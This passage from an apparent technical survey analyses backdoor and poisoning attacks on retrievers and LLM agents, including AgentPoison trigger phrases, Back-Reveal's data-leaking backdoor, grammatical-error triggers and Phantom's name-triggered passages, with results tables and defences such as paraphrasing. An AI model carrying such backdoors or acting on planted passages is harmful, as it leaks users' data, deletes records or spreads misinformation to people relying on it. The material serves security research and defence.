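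The clean score also makes the "how" backdoor seem harder to notice than it would be, because it leaves out questions that contain the trigger. An operator testing a downloaded retriever would not know the trigger and so could not remove those questions. A test on ordinary questions would include many with "how" and would probably reveal the loss. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in classifiers when they used the passive voice as a trigger. Accuracy on clean text fell by 4.5% on a set of film reviews where 3.0% already used the passive, but by less than 1% on a set where only 0.7% did. Accidental activation cannot explain all of the larger drop, which exceeds the share of reviews containing the trigger, but the drop was still visible in the test.

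In 2021, Yang and colleagues proposed a "false triggered rate" to measure accidental activation in classifiers. It is the attack success rate on texts that contain something resembling the trigger, such as part of a trigger sentence. One fragment of their trigger sentence about the cinema set off the backdoor 94% of the time. Too few test reviews contained the fragments naturally, so they added each fragment to all the suitable ones. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often people write those words.

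*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* measures false activations more directly, by running 5,000 general-purpose queries through backdoored language models. One-word triggers caused false activations in 0.8% to 1.2% of queries, and two-word combinations in at most 0.3%. An equivalent test for a retriever would run a large, unfiltered sample of real questions through the original and backdoored versions and compare the answers.

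Such a test would easily expose "how" but might miss "author". Only 0.8% of TriviaQA questions contain "author", so a 26-point loss on those questions would lower the overall score by just 0.2 points.

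## Optimised phrases and combinations of ordinary words

Two published designs use triggers that fall between a common word such as "author" and a nonsense string. AgentPoison uses a short computed phrase that looks roughly like English but hardly anyone would write. Back-Reveal uses everyday words and activates only when a query contains all the words in a chosen set.

### A phrase that leads to an empty region

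*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang et al., 2024) attacks agents that keep a memory of past tasks. Each record contains an earlier request and the action the agent took. When a new request arrives, a dense retriever finds the records with the most similar requests, and the language model treats them as examples to follow. The attacker adds a few false records, each pairing a request that contains the trigger phrase with a harmful action. The attacker does not alter the retriever, so the phrase itself must cause the retriever to return the false records, which TrojanRAG achieved by poisoning the retriever's training.

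The requests an agent normally receives fill only part of the vector space. AgentPoison's phrase moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region. The attacker's records also contain the phrase, so they lie in the same region and are the nearest records the retriever can find.

Requests with the phrase must lie far from ordinary requests (uniqueness) and close to each other (compactness). These retrievers compare only the directions of vectors, so angles on a circle can show why both properties matter. Suppose ordinary requests lie between 0° and 60°, requests with the phrase between 150° and 160°, and the planted records at 155°. A request with the phrase is then at most 5° from the planted records and at least 90° from any ordinary request.

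If the phrase gave compactness without uniqueness, requests containing it might all lie between 30° and 40°, with the planted records among them. Many ordinary requests would then retrieve those records too. If the phrase gave uniqueness but little compactness, the requests might be scattered between 120° and 300°. A request at 300° would be 145° from the planted records but only 60° from an ordinary record at 0°, so the attack would fail.

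Chen and colleagues also wanted the phrase to be readable, which can conflict with uniqueness because normal wording tends to resemble normal requests. When they dropped the uniqueness aim, perplexity fell slightly for two of their three agents but rose for the third. The effect on retrieval was much larger. For a question-answering agent, the retrieval success rate fell from 66% to 26% without the uniqueness aim and to 39% without the compactness aim. They say that accuracy on clean tasks depends more on compactness, but in their results it fell further without uniqueness for all three agents.

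### Results on three agents

The agents planned a car's movements, answered questions using Wikipedia passages, and managed health records. The table shows results with GPT-3.5 as the language model and one of the two retriever types tested. Success and accuracy are percentages.

| | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger phrase | "Be safe and make a discipline." | "Alec Nash election dominating Tasmania" | "mitchell stadiums" |
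| Records in memory | 23,000 | 10,000 | 700 |
| Planted records | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Retrieval success | 80.0 | 65.5 | 98.9 |
| Harmful action, if retrieval succeeded | 68.5 | 73.6 | 97.9 |
| Final harmful effect | 56.8 | 58.6 | 58.3 |
| Clean accuracy without attack | 91.6 | 66.7 | 73.0 |
| Clean accuracy under attack | 91.1 | 65.7 | 72.9 |

Chen and colleagues counted retrieval as a success only if every retrieved record was a planted one, which is stricter than requiring a planted record to appear in the top five. Across all combinations of agent, language model and retriever, retrieval succeeded in 81% of tests and the final harmful effect occurred in 63%. The abstract's "average attack success rate" of over 80% is the retrieval figure. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point on average and by four points in the worst case. Chen and colleagues say they planted fewer than 0.1% of the records,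 but the health agent had 2 planted records in about 700, or nearly 0.3%.

For the question-answering agent, retrieval success is better evidence than the final effect that the phrase works as intended, because the final effect counted any wrong or unhelpful answer. With Llama 3 and the other type of retriever, this agent got 49% of clean questions wrong without an attack. BadChain, a rival method, retrieved successfully for only 1.2% of triggered questions in that setting but still scored 45.1% for final effect. AgentPoison scored 72.5%, but many of those errors would probably have occurred anyway.

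Chen and colleagues tested the phrases across five open retrievers and on an OpenAI model available only through an online interface. The phrases often worked on retrievers they were not computed for, and transferred best between retrievers with similar training. The researchers suggest that a region left empty by one retriever is likely to be empty in another trained on similar data. An attacker might therefore not need the weights of the victim's retriever, although the main experiments assume access to them.

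### How readable the phrases are

To test the readability aim, Chen and colleagues computed phrases without it and compared the perplexity of whole requests containing each version.

| Agent | Perplexity with readability aim | Perplexity without it | Retrieval success with it (%) | Retrieval success without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 14.8 | 36.6 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Question answering | 76.6 | 81.8 | 65.5 | 67.7 |
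| Health records | 505.0 | 955.4 | 98.9 | 95.4 |

Making the phrases readable lowered retrieval success by at most a few points, but it reduced perplexity by widely varying amounts. In Chen and colleagues' plots, the perplexity of requests containing their phrases was almost indistinguishable from that of ordinary requests. Requests were easier to distinguish from ordinary ones when they contained phrases from GCG, a method that does not aim for readability, such as "tek##) zeb" for the health agent.

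Although the optimisation aims for readable phrases, a doctor would not put the health agent's phrase, "mitchell stadiums", in a question about a patient. The perplexity figures also cover the whole request, so a few odd words may have little effect on a long request's score.

When Chen and colleagues reworded the trigger phrases but kept their meaning, retrieval still succeeded in 66% to 88% of tests. This makes the attack more robust, but a user could also activate the backdoor by accident with a similar phrase. That seems very unlikely for the phrase about the Tasmanian election, but a passenger might well ask a car to be safe and disciplined. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often accidental activation would happen.

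### Who types the phrase

The experiments put the phrase directly into the request, so the success rates do not account for the difficulty of getting it there. In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) tested a version of AgentPoison on a memory with 1,000 invented entries. At least one planted record appeared in the top five results for every targeted query that contained the phrase, but for only 25% of targeted queries without it. Gowda notes that the attacker therefore needs access to the channel that carries the queries, for example by controlling the user interface or injecting text into the prompt.

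An attacker with an account on a shared system could type the phrase themselves. In the health experiment, the harmful action was deleting a patient's data, so the person harmed need not be the one who types the phrase. Deceiving another user is harder, because the phrase has to appear in that user's request.

*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding the trigger in a web page, shared document or email that the victim asks an agent to summarise. *MemVenom* (2026) places it in what a web-browsing agent observes. The user then types nothing unusual, but the attacker must reach the agent twice, once to poison its memory and once to deliver the trigger. An attacker who can do this could often put harmful instructions in the second document instead, although a filter might catch those and miss a harmless-looking phrase.

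Wang and colleagues also object that AgentPoison assumes the attacker can write directly to the memory, whereas many systems select and rewrite what they store. Gowda's results support this. Retrieval success fell from 100% to zero when the planted records were processed by Mem0, a memory product that uses a language model to rewrite entries. MemPoison's own triggers resemble names because rewriting tends to leave names intact.

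An attack can also work without a trigger phrase. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, in which an attacker sends an agent queries that plant records, which later mislead other users. The victims only have to ask about the targeted subject. In Gowda's test, however, MINJA's records came up for only 14% of targeted queries. The AgentPoison phrase makes retrieval much more reliable, but someone has to include it in the query.

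### Several ordinary words at once

Back-Reveal, the attack in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (April 2026), avoids this problem by using trigger words that the intended victims already write. The attacker trains the backdoor into a language model that can use search and memory tools, then publishes the model as an assistant for a particular field. The retriever is unaltered, so this is not a retrieval backdoor. When the trigger words appear, the model looks up stored information about the user and sends it to the attacker's server in a request disguised as a search.

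Each trigger is a set of one to five words that can appear anywhere in the query. For people who stream video, one set is "OBS" (a streaming program), "Twitch" (a streaming site) and "RTMP" (a format for sending video). For people caring for a relative with Alzheimer's disease, one set is "memory" and "care".

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They measured activation on 1,000 triggered queries in each setting and false activation on general-purpose queries. The ranges cover all three models, and the activation ranges also cover three fields.

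| Words in trigger | Activation on triggered queries (%) | False activation on general queries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6 | 0.8–1.2 |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4 | 0.2–0.3 |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1 | 0.1–0.2 |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8 | 0.1 |

Adding a second word to the trigger removed most of the false activations, and later words made little difference. Longer triggers also look more reliable because their success rate is higher, but that rate covers only queries that contain every trigger word. A streamer's question is much less likely to contain five particular words than one, so an attack with a longer trigger reaches fewer people.

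The test leaves out the queries most likely to cause false alarms. General-purpose queries seldom mention streaming software, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a streamer writes "OBS" but not "Twitch". The clean training examples contained no trigger words, so the model did not learn from them to ignore an incomplete set of triggers.

Huang and colleagues trained their two-word backdoor with examples that paired only one of the words with a normal answer. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, the backdoor in one model still activated on 39% of prompts that had just one word. With 10% poisoned, the rate for that model was about 1% or less. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a similar difficulty when combining "cf" with a minimum text length. The model could learn to respond mainly to "cf", so the researchers had to choose training examples that taught both conditions.

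### Why three words are less specific than they seem

Adding words lets an attacker adjust the trigger's specificity, that is, how few queries it matches. Suppose each of three words occurs in 5% of queries, independently of the others. The share of queries with all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 1 in 8,000. A service that handles a million queries a day would receive 125 of them.

Real words are not independent, because people write about topics. Suppose instead that 10% of queries are about streaming, and that each word occurs in half of those queries and nowhere else. Each word still occurs in 5% of all queries. But even if the words are independent within the topic, all three now occur together in

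0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125

or 1 query in 80, which is a hundred times as many.

| Words required | Matches per million, independent words | Matches per million, words from one topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 125 | 12,500 |

Even repetitions of a single word cluster in this way. *Know thy corpus!* (2020), a study of web text, cites the finding that a topical word with probability p of appearing in a text has a probability of about p/2 of appearing twice, instead of p². For a word with p = 5%, that is 2.5% instead of 0.25%.

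Back-Reveal's triggers cluster by design. The researchers looked for pairs of words with high pointwise mutual information, a measure that Church and Hanks proposed for word association in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. It is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

The researchers required a value above 2. With base-2 logarithms, this means the words occur together more than four times as often as chance predicts. In the streaming example, two of the words occur together ten times as often as chance predicts, which gives a value of about 3.3. Multiplying the separate frequencies would therefore greatly underestimate how often such a trigger occurs.

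This clustering suits an attacker who wants to reach one group. Requiring a second word from the same topic excludes most people outside the group but keeps many inside it. In the example, the second word excludes half of the streaming queries that contain the first. Words from unrelated topics would better suit an attacker who wants to avoid accidental activation, but hardly anyone would then activate the backdoor unprompted.

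The attacker can also adjust specificity with a single word. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger appears in the model's own answer. The researchers chose "dormant" because it was rare in three collections of chatbot conversations but could appear naturally in answers about volcanoes, bank accounts or biology. They rejected "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, because it was too hard to get a model to say it without suspicious prompting.

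Triggers that require an exact combination of words may be harder to use in a dense retriever. Each added word moves the query's vector, so a query with two of the three trigger words may already be close to the planted passage. An attacker could train the retriever to ignore incomplete sets, as Huang and colleagues did with language models, but the Back-Reveal experiments do not show how well that would work.

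## Grammatical errors as the trigger

The triggers covered so far are particular words or phrases. In *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Passage Retrievers for Disseminating Misinformation*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor triggered by grammatical mistakes, such as a wrong article or verb form, in a question on any subject. Their attacker wants to spread misinformation or advertising widely and therefore needs a natural trigger.

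In one example, a user asks "How tall is the actor who plays Hagrid in Harry Potter?" and the retriever returns a passage that mentions the actor, Robbie Coltrane. If the user types "actors" instead of "actor" and "during" instead of "in", the retriever returns an advertisement for a fringed skirt. The advertisement also contains mistakes, and begins "Introducing our the fabulous Fringe Skirt!"

### How errors come to match errors

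The attacker adds grammatical errors to some of the question-passage pairs on which the victim will train a dense retriever. Both the question and the passage contain errors, but the passage still answers the question. One pair matches "Who starring in the movie Logan's Run?" with a passage that calls the film "an 1976 American science fiction action films". The training data contains no advertising or false answers, so someone reading it would find only bad grammar. The attacker then adds passages with similar errors to the corpus. The attacker doesn't need the retriever's weights or any knowledge of how the victim trains it, but must be able to tamper with both the training data and the corpus.

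A simplified model shows why this works. Suppose the retriever scores a passage on how well its subject matches the question, and adds a bonus, b, if the question and the passage both contain errors. With invented numbers, the two passages in the Hagrid example might score as follows.

| Passage | Score for the correct question | Score for the faulty question |
|---|---|---|
| Coltrane passage, no errors | 5 | 5 |
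| Skirt advertisement, with errors | 1 | 1 + b |

In an ordinary retriever, b is close to zero. Once b exceeds 4, the advertisement comes first for the faulty question, while the results for the correct question stay the same. Training on the altered pairs raises b because the right passage for a faulty question contains errors and most competing passages do not, so shared errors help the retriever pick out the right passage. A real retriever has no separate bonus, but its vectors can come to encode errors in much the same way.

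The question's topic still matters in this model, because a planted passage on a related topic needs a smaller bonus to be retrieved. One published example fits this: the question "What college do John Nash went to?" retrieved a planted passage about a high-school debater called Adam, which has nothing to do with Nash but is also about education.

### Results on five sets of questions

Long and colleagues took their errors from NUCLE, a collection of essays by students at the National University of Singapore in which annotators had marked 27 types of error. From the corrections they compiled about a thousand substitutions, such as "a" for "the", and applied each with a probability based on how often the students had made it. They altered 20% of the training pairs, ten times the share that Cheng and colleagues poisoned for TrojanRAG on Natural Questions.

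The retriever followed the design by Karpukhin and colleagues and used the same corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The attacker's passages were 10,000 (0.048% of the corpus) randomly chosen Wikipedia passages with errors added. An attack succeeded if at least one of these passages appeared in the top five results. The table shows the success rates as percentages.

| Dataset | Altered training pairs (approx.) | Unaltered retriever, clean questions | Backdoored retriever, clean questions | Backdoored retriever, faulty questions |
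|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuratedTREC | 220 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 8.8 |
| WebQuestions | 480 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 12.5 |
| Natural Questions | 11,800 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 18.9 |
| TriviaQA | 12,100 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 41.9 |
| SQuAD | 14,000 | 0.20 | 1.46 | 52.2 |

If a retriever returned five passages at random, at least one would be a planted passage about 0.24% of the time (5 × 0.048%). The unaltered retriever's rates on clean questions are of that order, so it returns planted passages about as often as chance would predict. On SQuAD, the backdoored retriever returned at least one for about one clean question in 70.

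Success rose with the number of altered training pairs, assuming each dataset had its own retriever, as seems to be the case. A few hundred pairs were enough for a success rate of around 10%. The number of pairs cannot be the only cause, because Natural Questions and TriviaQA had almost the same number but very different results. The unaltered retriever also did worst on SQuAD, finding a correct passage in the top five for only 33% of questions. Shared errors may matter more when the retriever is less reliable at matching subjects.

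The backdoor did little damage to ordinary searches. On every dataset, the share of clean questions with a correct passage in the top five was within about one percentage point of the unaltered retriever's share.

These success rates are lower than most reported for TrojanRAG or AgentPoison, but they measure something different. Here, retrieving any of 10,000 passages counts as a success, and no language model reads the results. A language model might ignore the skirt advertisement, but someone reading a page of search results would at least see it. An attacker with one message to spread would also have to write it into many passages. The experiments do not show how often a single passage would appear.

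The planted passages do not have to resemble encyclopedia text. In a smaller test with 210,000 passages, 100 of them planted, Long and colleagues used film reviews containing grammatical errors instead of altered Wikipedia passages. The top-five success rate on WebQuestions was 9.1% with the reviews and 6.6% with the Wikipedia text.

### How much the backdoor adds

The main results compare a backdoored retriever on faulty questions with an unaltered one on clean questions, so both the retriever and the questions differ. They do not show how often an unaltered retriever would return the planted passages for faulty questions. That measurement matters because even an unaltered retriever may match badly written questions with badly written passages.

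A later version of the study, published under a new title, includes the missing control for another retriever, Contriever. Here are the percentages of faulty questions for which each retriever returned a planted passage.

| Results examined | Unaltered Contriever | Backdoored Contriever |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Top 5 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Top 10 | 3.5 | 15.9 |
| Top 25 | 8.9 | 35.5 |

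The backdoor thus accounts for about 7 of the 9 points in the top five. Contriever also lost more on clean questions than the main retriever did. Its top-100 recall fell from 81.5% to 76.9%, which an operator comparing it with the original might notice.

The evidence for the main retriever is only indirect. Long and colleagues trained several backdoored versions on WebQuestions using different training methods, and the least affected returned a planted passage for only 3.5% of faulty questions. The errors in the questions and passages therefore probably do not produce a high rate by themselves, and they seem very unlikely to explain most of the 52% on SQuAD.

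The control is also missing for accuracy. On Natural Questions, the backdoored retriever returned a correct passage in its top five results for 67.4% of clean questions and 47.9% of those with grammatical errors. Planted passages cannot explain the whole 19.5-point drop, because only 13.6% of the questions with errors had a planted passage and no correct one.

Grammatical mistakes make ordinary retrievers worse too. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) tested two unaltered retrievers on rewritten questions. Random typing errors reduced recall in the top five by 22% of its original value for Contriever and by 15% for ModernBERT Embed. Translating the questions into Afrikaans and back, which tends to garble their grammar, reduced it by about 20% for each retriever. In the backdoor experiments, the equivalent losses were 18% to 33%, depending on the dataset. The comparison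 is rough because the kinds of error differed, but much of that loss could be the normal effect of badly written questions.

### Why hard negatives strengthen the attack

The victim's training method strongly affects the backdoor. During training, the right passage for a question competes with wrong passages, called negatives. In-batch negatives, which take the least computation to obtain, are the right passages for other questions in the same batch of training examples. They are usually about something else, so they are easy to reject. Hard negatives look relevant but do not contain the answer. Here, BM25 retrieved them from the clean corpus by searching for passages similar to the question.

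Long and colleagues compared several mixtures on WebQuestions. All figures in the table are percentages for the top five results.

| Negatives for each question | Right passage found, clean questions | Planted passage returned, clean questions | Planted passage returned, faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | 51.1 | 0.10 | 3.5 |
| 127 in-batch, 128 hard | 59.7 | 0.30 | 12.5 |
| 63 in-batch, 64 hard | 60.9 | 0.25 | 10.3 |
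| 63 in-batch without altered examples, 64 hard | 58.0 | 7.19 | 50.1 |
| 128 hard | 60.2 | 14.47 | 59.9 |

The simplified model helps explain the pattern. The right passage for a faulty question scores 5 + b. A hard negative on the same subject might score 4, and because it has no errors, a larger b widens the gap. An altered in-batch negative has a different subject but also contains errors, so it might score 1 + b, and a larger b does not widen the gap. When 20% of the pairs are altered, about 25 of the 127 in-batch negatives contain errors. According to the researchers, these altered negatives push faulty texts apart, whereas clean hard negatives let them cluster together.

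To test this explanation, Long and colleagues removed the altered examples from the in-batch negatives and changed nothing else. Success on faulty questions rose from 10% to 50%. This is good evidence for the explanation, although a real attacker could not make the same change, because the victim chooses the negatives and doesn't know which examples are altered.

Training with only hard negatives gave the highest success rate but made the backdoor much less selective. The retriever returned planted passages for one in seven clean questions, which somebody would probably notice. An operator could weaken the attack by training with only in-batch negatives, but the retriever would then find the right passage for 51% of clean questions instead of about 60%. Few operators would accept that loss to prevent an attack they had no reason to suspect.

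### Which errors work best

The main experiments mixed all 27 types of error. Long and colleagues also trained retrievers with one type at a time, using the same type in the test questions.

| Type of error | Planted passage in top five, faulty questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Prepositions | 2.2 |
| Singular and plural nouns | 9.0 |
| Articles and other determiners | 13.2 |
| Word choice (synonyms) | 20.2 |
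| Verb forms | 20.4 |

It is unclear why prepositions did so badly. They usually add little to a question's meaning, but articles add even less and were six times as successful. Verb forms alone worked better than the mixture of all types, which scored 12.5% on the same dataset with the full corpus and 6.6% with the smaller corpus. An attacker who chose verb forms would have a more reliable trigger but would miss users who make other mistakes.

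The software created the word-choice errors by replacing words with synonyms from a dictionary database. The result can be a correct sentence with a slightly odd word in it, so these are not really grammatical errors. A retriever can apparently learn unusual vocabulary as a trigger by the same method, which means a user could set off that version of the backdoor without making any mistake.

Software inserted all the errors in these experiments, and the published examples contain quite a lot of them. "Who was Jessica Simpsons marry to?" has two errors in six words, although the stated limit was 10% of a sentence. Long and colleagues report that raising the limit did not increase success by much, so the number of errors may not be critical. They do not report separate results for questions with a single error.

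### Filtering the corpus and paraphrasing the question

Long and colleagues tested whether filters could find the planted passages in the corpus. They used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to calculate how likely each passage's wording was. The planted passages' scores overlapped with those of ordinary Wikipedia text, whereas passages from a different attack, which optimises strings of words without regard for readability, stood out clearly. Filtering by the length of each passage's vector also failed.

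The first result is not very surprising, because a few odd words have little effect on the score of a long text, as with AgentPoison's phrases, and a rare surname or technical term can be as unlikely as a wrong article. A current language model asked to proofread the passages would easily spot "I were very worried", which is in one of them. But proofreading 21 million passages would be expensive, and in a corpus of forum posts or customer emails, many innocent passages would also contain errors.

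Paraphrasing the question worked much better. In the later version of the study, the researchers asked ChatGPT to rewrite each faulty question before the search. They tested this on WebQuestions with the smaller corpus.

| Question | Planted passage in top 5 (%) | Planted passage in top 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| Faulty | 6.6 | 15.3 |
| Faulty, then paraphrased | 0.10 | 1.3 |

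The dataset has about 2,000 test questions, so 0.10% is two of them. The paraphrased questions were no more likely to retrieve a planted passage than questions that had never contained an error.

The researchers nevertheless call this defence impractical, because developers would have to foresee the attack and because a paraphrase may change the meaning of the question. The first objection is weak. Operators have good reason to correct questions even without an attack, since errors make ordinary retrieval worse. In many systems, such as the one in *Search-R1*, a language model already writes the search queries, and it would remove the trigger even if nobody planned a defence.

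A language model could copy a user's mistakes into its queries, but this seems uncommon. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 language models requests written at different levels of English and found that the models mostly did not reproduce spelling and grammatical errors in their responses. They tested writing tasks, not search queries. Even if the model leaves out the errors, they still reach the retriever when the system also passes on the user's own words, as the *Agentic-R* design does.

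The second objection is stronger. The paraphrasing test measured only how often planted passages appeared, so it does not show whether the retriever still found the right ones. After an automatic filter had removed the worst of their own rewritten questions, Cao and colleagues checked 250 by hand and found that about 95% still had the same answer. They also found that HyDE, in which a language model drafts a hypothetical answer to search with, did not make systems much less sensitive to how a question was written. Rewriting questions can therefore remove this trigger without fully fixing retrieval.

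### Who would set off the backdoor

This trigger depends on how people write, so it affects a different group of victims than a name or a topic would. The errors came from students' essays in Singapore, and the later version of the study attributes them to non-native learners. People writing in a second language would probably set off the backdoor more often than others, as would people who drop an article or a verb ending when typing in a hurry. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) names spelling and grammatical errors as two common faults in people's queries, but the backdoor researchers had no measured error rate for searches.

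They also did not test questions in which real users had made the mistakes, the kind of test Xu and colleagues ran for "author". There is a hint in the results on Natural Questions, whose unmodified Google searches the researchers treated as clean. The backdoored retriever returned planted passages for 0.53% of them, the same rate as the unaltered retriever. Either these questions contain few errors of the relevant kinds, or natural slips activate the backdoor less reliably than inserted ones. A test on questions written by learners of English would help settle this.

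Dialect may also matter, because some forms that a language teacher would mark as errors are standard in other varieties of English. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) studied health questions in African American Language, including one that begins "about 2 weeks ago she notice she had a lump". A retriever trained to react to verb forms could easily treat "notice" as a trigger. In matched pairs of questions that differed only in dialect, a simple classifier could tell the two dialects apart almost perfectly from the query vectors, so the vectors contain the information a backdoor would need. Nobody has tested whether dialect activates this backdoor.

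These groups already get worse results from systems without a backdoor. Tang and colleagues scored each search as 1 divided by the rank of the doctor's reply that answered the question. All six retrievers they tested, including BM25, scored lower for African American Language than for mainstream American English. The average gap was 0.02 to 0.05 for the matched pairs and 0.03 to 0.09 for questions written by real patients, although the patients' questions also differed in subject. Translating the questions into mainstream English did not close the gap. Zhou and colleagues found that the quality of language models' answers also fell slightly as the English of the request became less fluent.

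Unaltered retrievers also perform worse on ungrammatical questions, which could hide the backdoor. An operator who noticed the poor results might attribute them to this existing gap. Reading the returned passages would reveal more than the accuracy scores. When an ordinary retriever fails on an ungrammatical question, it will return something irrelevant, but it is unlikely to favor passages that are themselves full of mistakes.

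## Names of people and brands: Phantom

Using a name as the trigger, instead of grammatical errors, selects people by what they ask about rather than how they write. This suits an attacker with a particular target. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which one planted passage is meant to be retrieved only when a query contains a chosen name, such as "LeBron James" or "Xbox". The passage instructs the language model, for example, to write a negative response about the person or company.

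The attacker does not change the retriever or its training data, but in the main experiments has a copy of the retriever's weights. The attacker plants only one passage, compared with 6,000 for TrojanRAG on Natural Questions and 10,000 in the grammar experiments. If the system searches the files on someone's computer, the attacker could send the passage by email.

### Close with the name, far without it

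The attacker takes a set of unrelated questions and makes a copy of each with the name added at the end. The attacker then looks for a passage that is, on average, as similar as possible to the copies and as dissimilar as possible to the originals.

Suppose one question is "how much does it cost per month" and its copy ends in "Netflix". A passage about monthly costs would match both versions, so it would gain nothing from this pair. A passage can gain only from the change that "Netflix" makes to the query's vector. If the name changes other queries in a similar way, a passage that gains from this change will be retrieved for those too, whatever the rest of the question is about.

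AgentPoison relies on a similar contrast, but its attacker can choose a phrase that moves requests into an empty region. An attacker targeting people who ask about Netflix can't change how "Netflix" affects the vectors and can adjust only the passage.

Repeating the name does not work. Chaudhari and colleagues wrote passages that repeated the name many times and then gave the instruction. For "Xbox", "LeBron James" and "Netflix", these passages never reached the top five results. The researchers think this is because a well-trained retriever responds to the overall meaning of a query, not just to the presence of a word.

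### Tests on questions that already contained the name

The attacker prepares the passage using unrelated questions with the name added, but Chaudhari and colleagues tested it on questions from MS MARCO in which Bing users had typed the name. They selected 25 questions for each name and ran each experiment three times. The corpus had more than 8 million passages. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the planted passage failed to reach the top five. Contriever-MSMARCO is a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, and DPR is the retriever design by Karpukhin and colleagues.

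| Name | Contriever | Contriever-MSMARCO | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | 0.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Netflix | 2.7 | 40.0 | 29.3 |
| LeBron James | 4.0 | 6.7 | 62.0 |
| Amazon | 9.3 | not tested | not tested |
| iPhone | 9.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Xbox | 10.7 | 48.0 | 36.7 |

With Contriever, the attack nearly always worked. The names in that column differ little, since even 10.7% is only eight failures in 75 trials. In other tests of "Xbox" with similar settings, the failure rate ranged from 1.3% to 12%. On two other sets of questions, "NFL", "Olympics", "basketball" and "Disney" had failure rates between 0% and 16.7%. These rates also varied with the instruction in the passage. For "basketball", the rate was 3.5% with an instruction to refuse to answer and 10.7% with one to give a negative opinion.

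The other two retrievers were harder to attack, although the planted text for DPR was longer. The names' order of reliability also reversed between the two. "LeBron James" was the least reliable trigger with DPR and the most reliable with Contriever-MSMARCO. A name's reliability as a trigger therefore depends on the retriever.

These tests are better evidence about ordinary users than the TrojanRAG results, because the names occurred naturally. But the attacker also wants the passage to stay hidden when a question doesn't contain the name, and the evidence for that is limited to a few examples. Chaudhari and colleagues do not report how often the passage came up for such questions. They also did not test questions that refer to the target in another way, such as "Microsoft's games console".

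### Why some triggers work and others fail

Near the end of their study, Chaudhari and colleagues ask which words can work as triggers at all. They call a trigger viable if a passage could exist that meets two conditions:

- For every query with the trigger, it scores higher than the lowest-ranked passage that the retriever would otherwise return.
- For every query without the trigger, it scores lower than that passage.

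This is possible only if the trigger changes the query's vector enough. An attacker who trains the retriever can make it react to almost any word, which is how Xu and colleagues turned "how" and "##" into triggers. Phantom's attacker has to use words the retriever already reacts to. "How" would probably be a poor choice, because it appears in questions on every subject and does little to indicate which passage is relevant. A name usually determines what the question is about, so the retriever should react to it strongly.

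The researchers made viability easier to estimate by replacing the score of the lowest-ranked passage with a fixed threshold. Viability then depends on whether a flat boundary can separate the vectors of queries with the trigger from those of queries without it. For nearly every trigger, such a boundary almost perfectly separated 50 queries with the trigger from 50 without it. This result is not very informative, because Contriever's vectors have 768 dimensions, and a flat boundary in that many dimensions can divide almost any 100 points into any two groups.

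They therefore used a simpler measure, the distance between the average vector of the queries with the trigger and the average vector of those without it. The attacker's objective shows why this is a sensible choice. If the retriever uses the dot product, the planted passage's average advantage on queries with the trigger is

v · (m₁ − m₀)

where v is the passage's vector, m₁ is the average vector with the trigger and m₀ is the average without it. For a passage vector of a given length, this is largest when v points in the same direction as m₁ − m₀. The advantage then equals the length of v multiplied by the distance between the averages.

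In an invented example with vectors of two numbers, queries without the trigger average (0.5, 0.1) and queries with "Xbox" average (0.3, 0.8), a distance of about 0.73. Queries with "best" average (0.5, 0.2), a distance of only 0.1. A passage vector of length 2 could have an average advantage of up to 1.46 for "Xbox" but only 0.2 for "best". If scores typically vary by half a point from one query to the next, the "best" passage will either miss many of the queries it should match or appear for many that it should not.

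Chaudhari and colleagues checked the distance measure by attacking with 198 triggers taken from the vocabulary of MS MARCO queries. They counted a trigger as viable if the attack succeeded more than once, because this threshold divided the triggers roughly in half. The distance predicted viability reasonably well, and did so best when it was very large or very small.

In this test, about half of the 198 triggers succeeded at most once, while the six names in the main experiments succeeded at least 89% of the time with Contriever. The researchers had chosen well-known brands and celebrities for the main experiments, so those success rates should not be generalized to every word an attacker might want to use. The test does not provide a list of which names work well and which do not.

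Attackers and operators can both calculate the distance without building a corpus or running the attack. An operator could use it to find the names the retriever is most sensitive to and check the results for those names more often.

### Competition from genuine passages

The fixed threshold doesn't account for competition from genuine passages, which matters a great deal for famous names. A corpus that covers all of Wikipedia or the web already contains many passages about the iPhone, and the planted passage has to outrank them. AgentPoison's phrases avoid this competition because they move queries to a region of the embedding space with no genuine records.

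Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, reran Phantom while testing a defence. They planted five passages for the trigger "iPhone" and added the word to 200 questions from each of three datasets. The retriever returned ten passages per question, so all five planted ones could appear each time, for a maximum of 1,000 appearances per dataset. Their version of Contriever had also been trained further on MS MARCO. The last two columns show how often Llama 2 gave the refusal that the planted passages were designed to produce.

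| Dataset | Planted passages retrieved, Contriever | Planted passages retrieved, DPR | Refusals, Contriever (%) | Refusals, DPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 964 | 145 | 99.5 | 24.0 |
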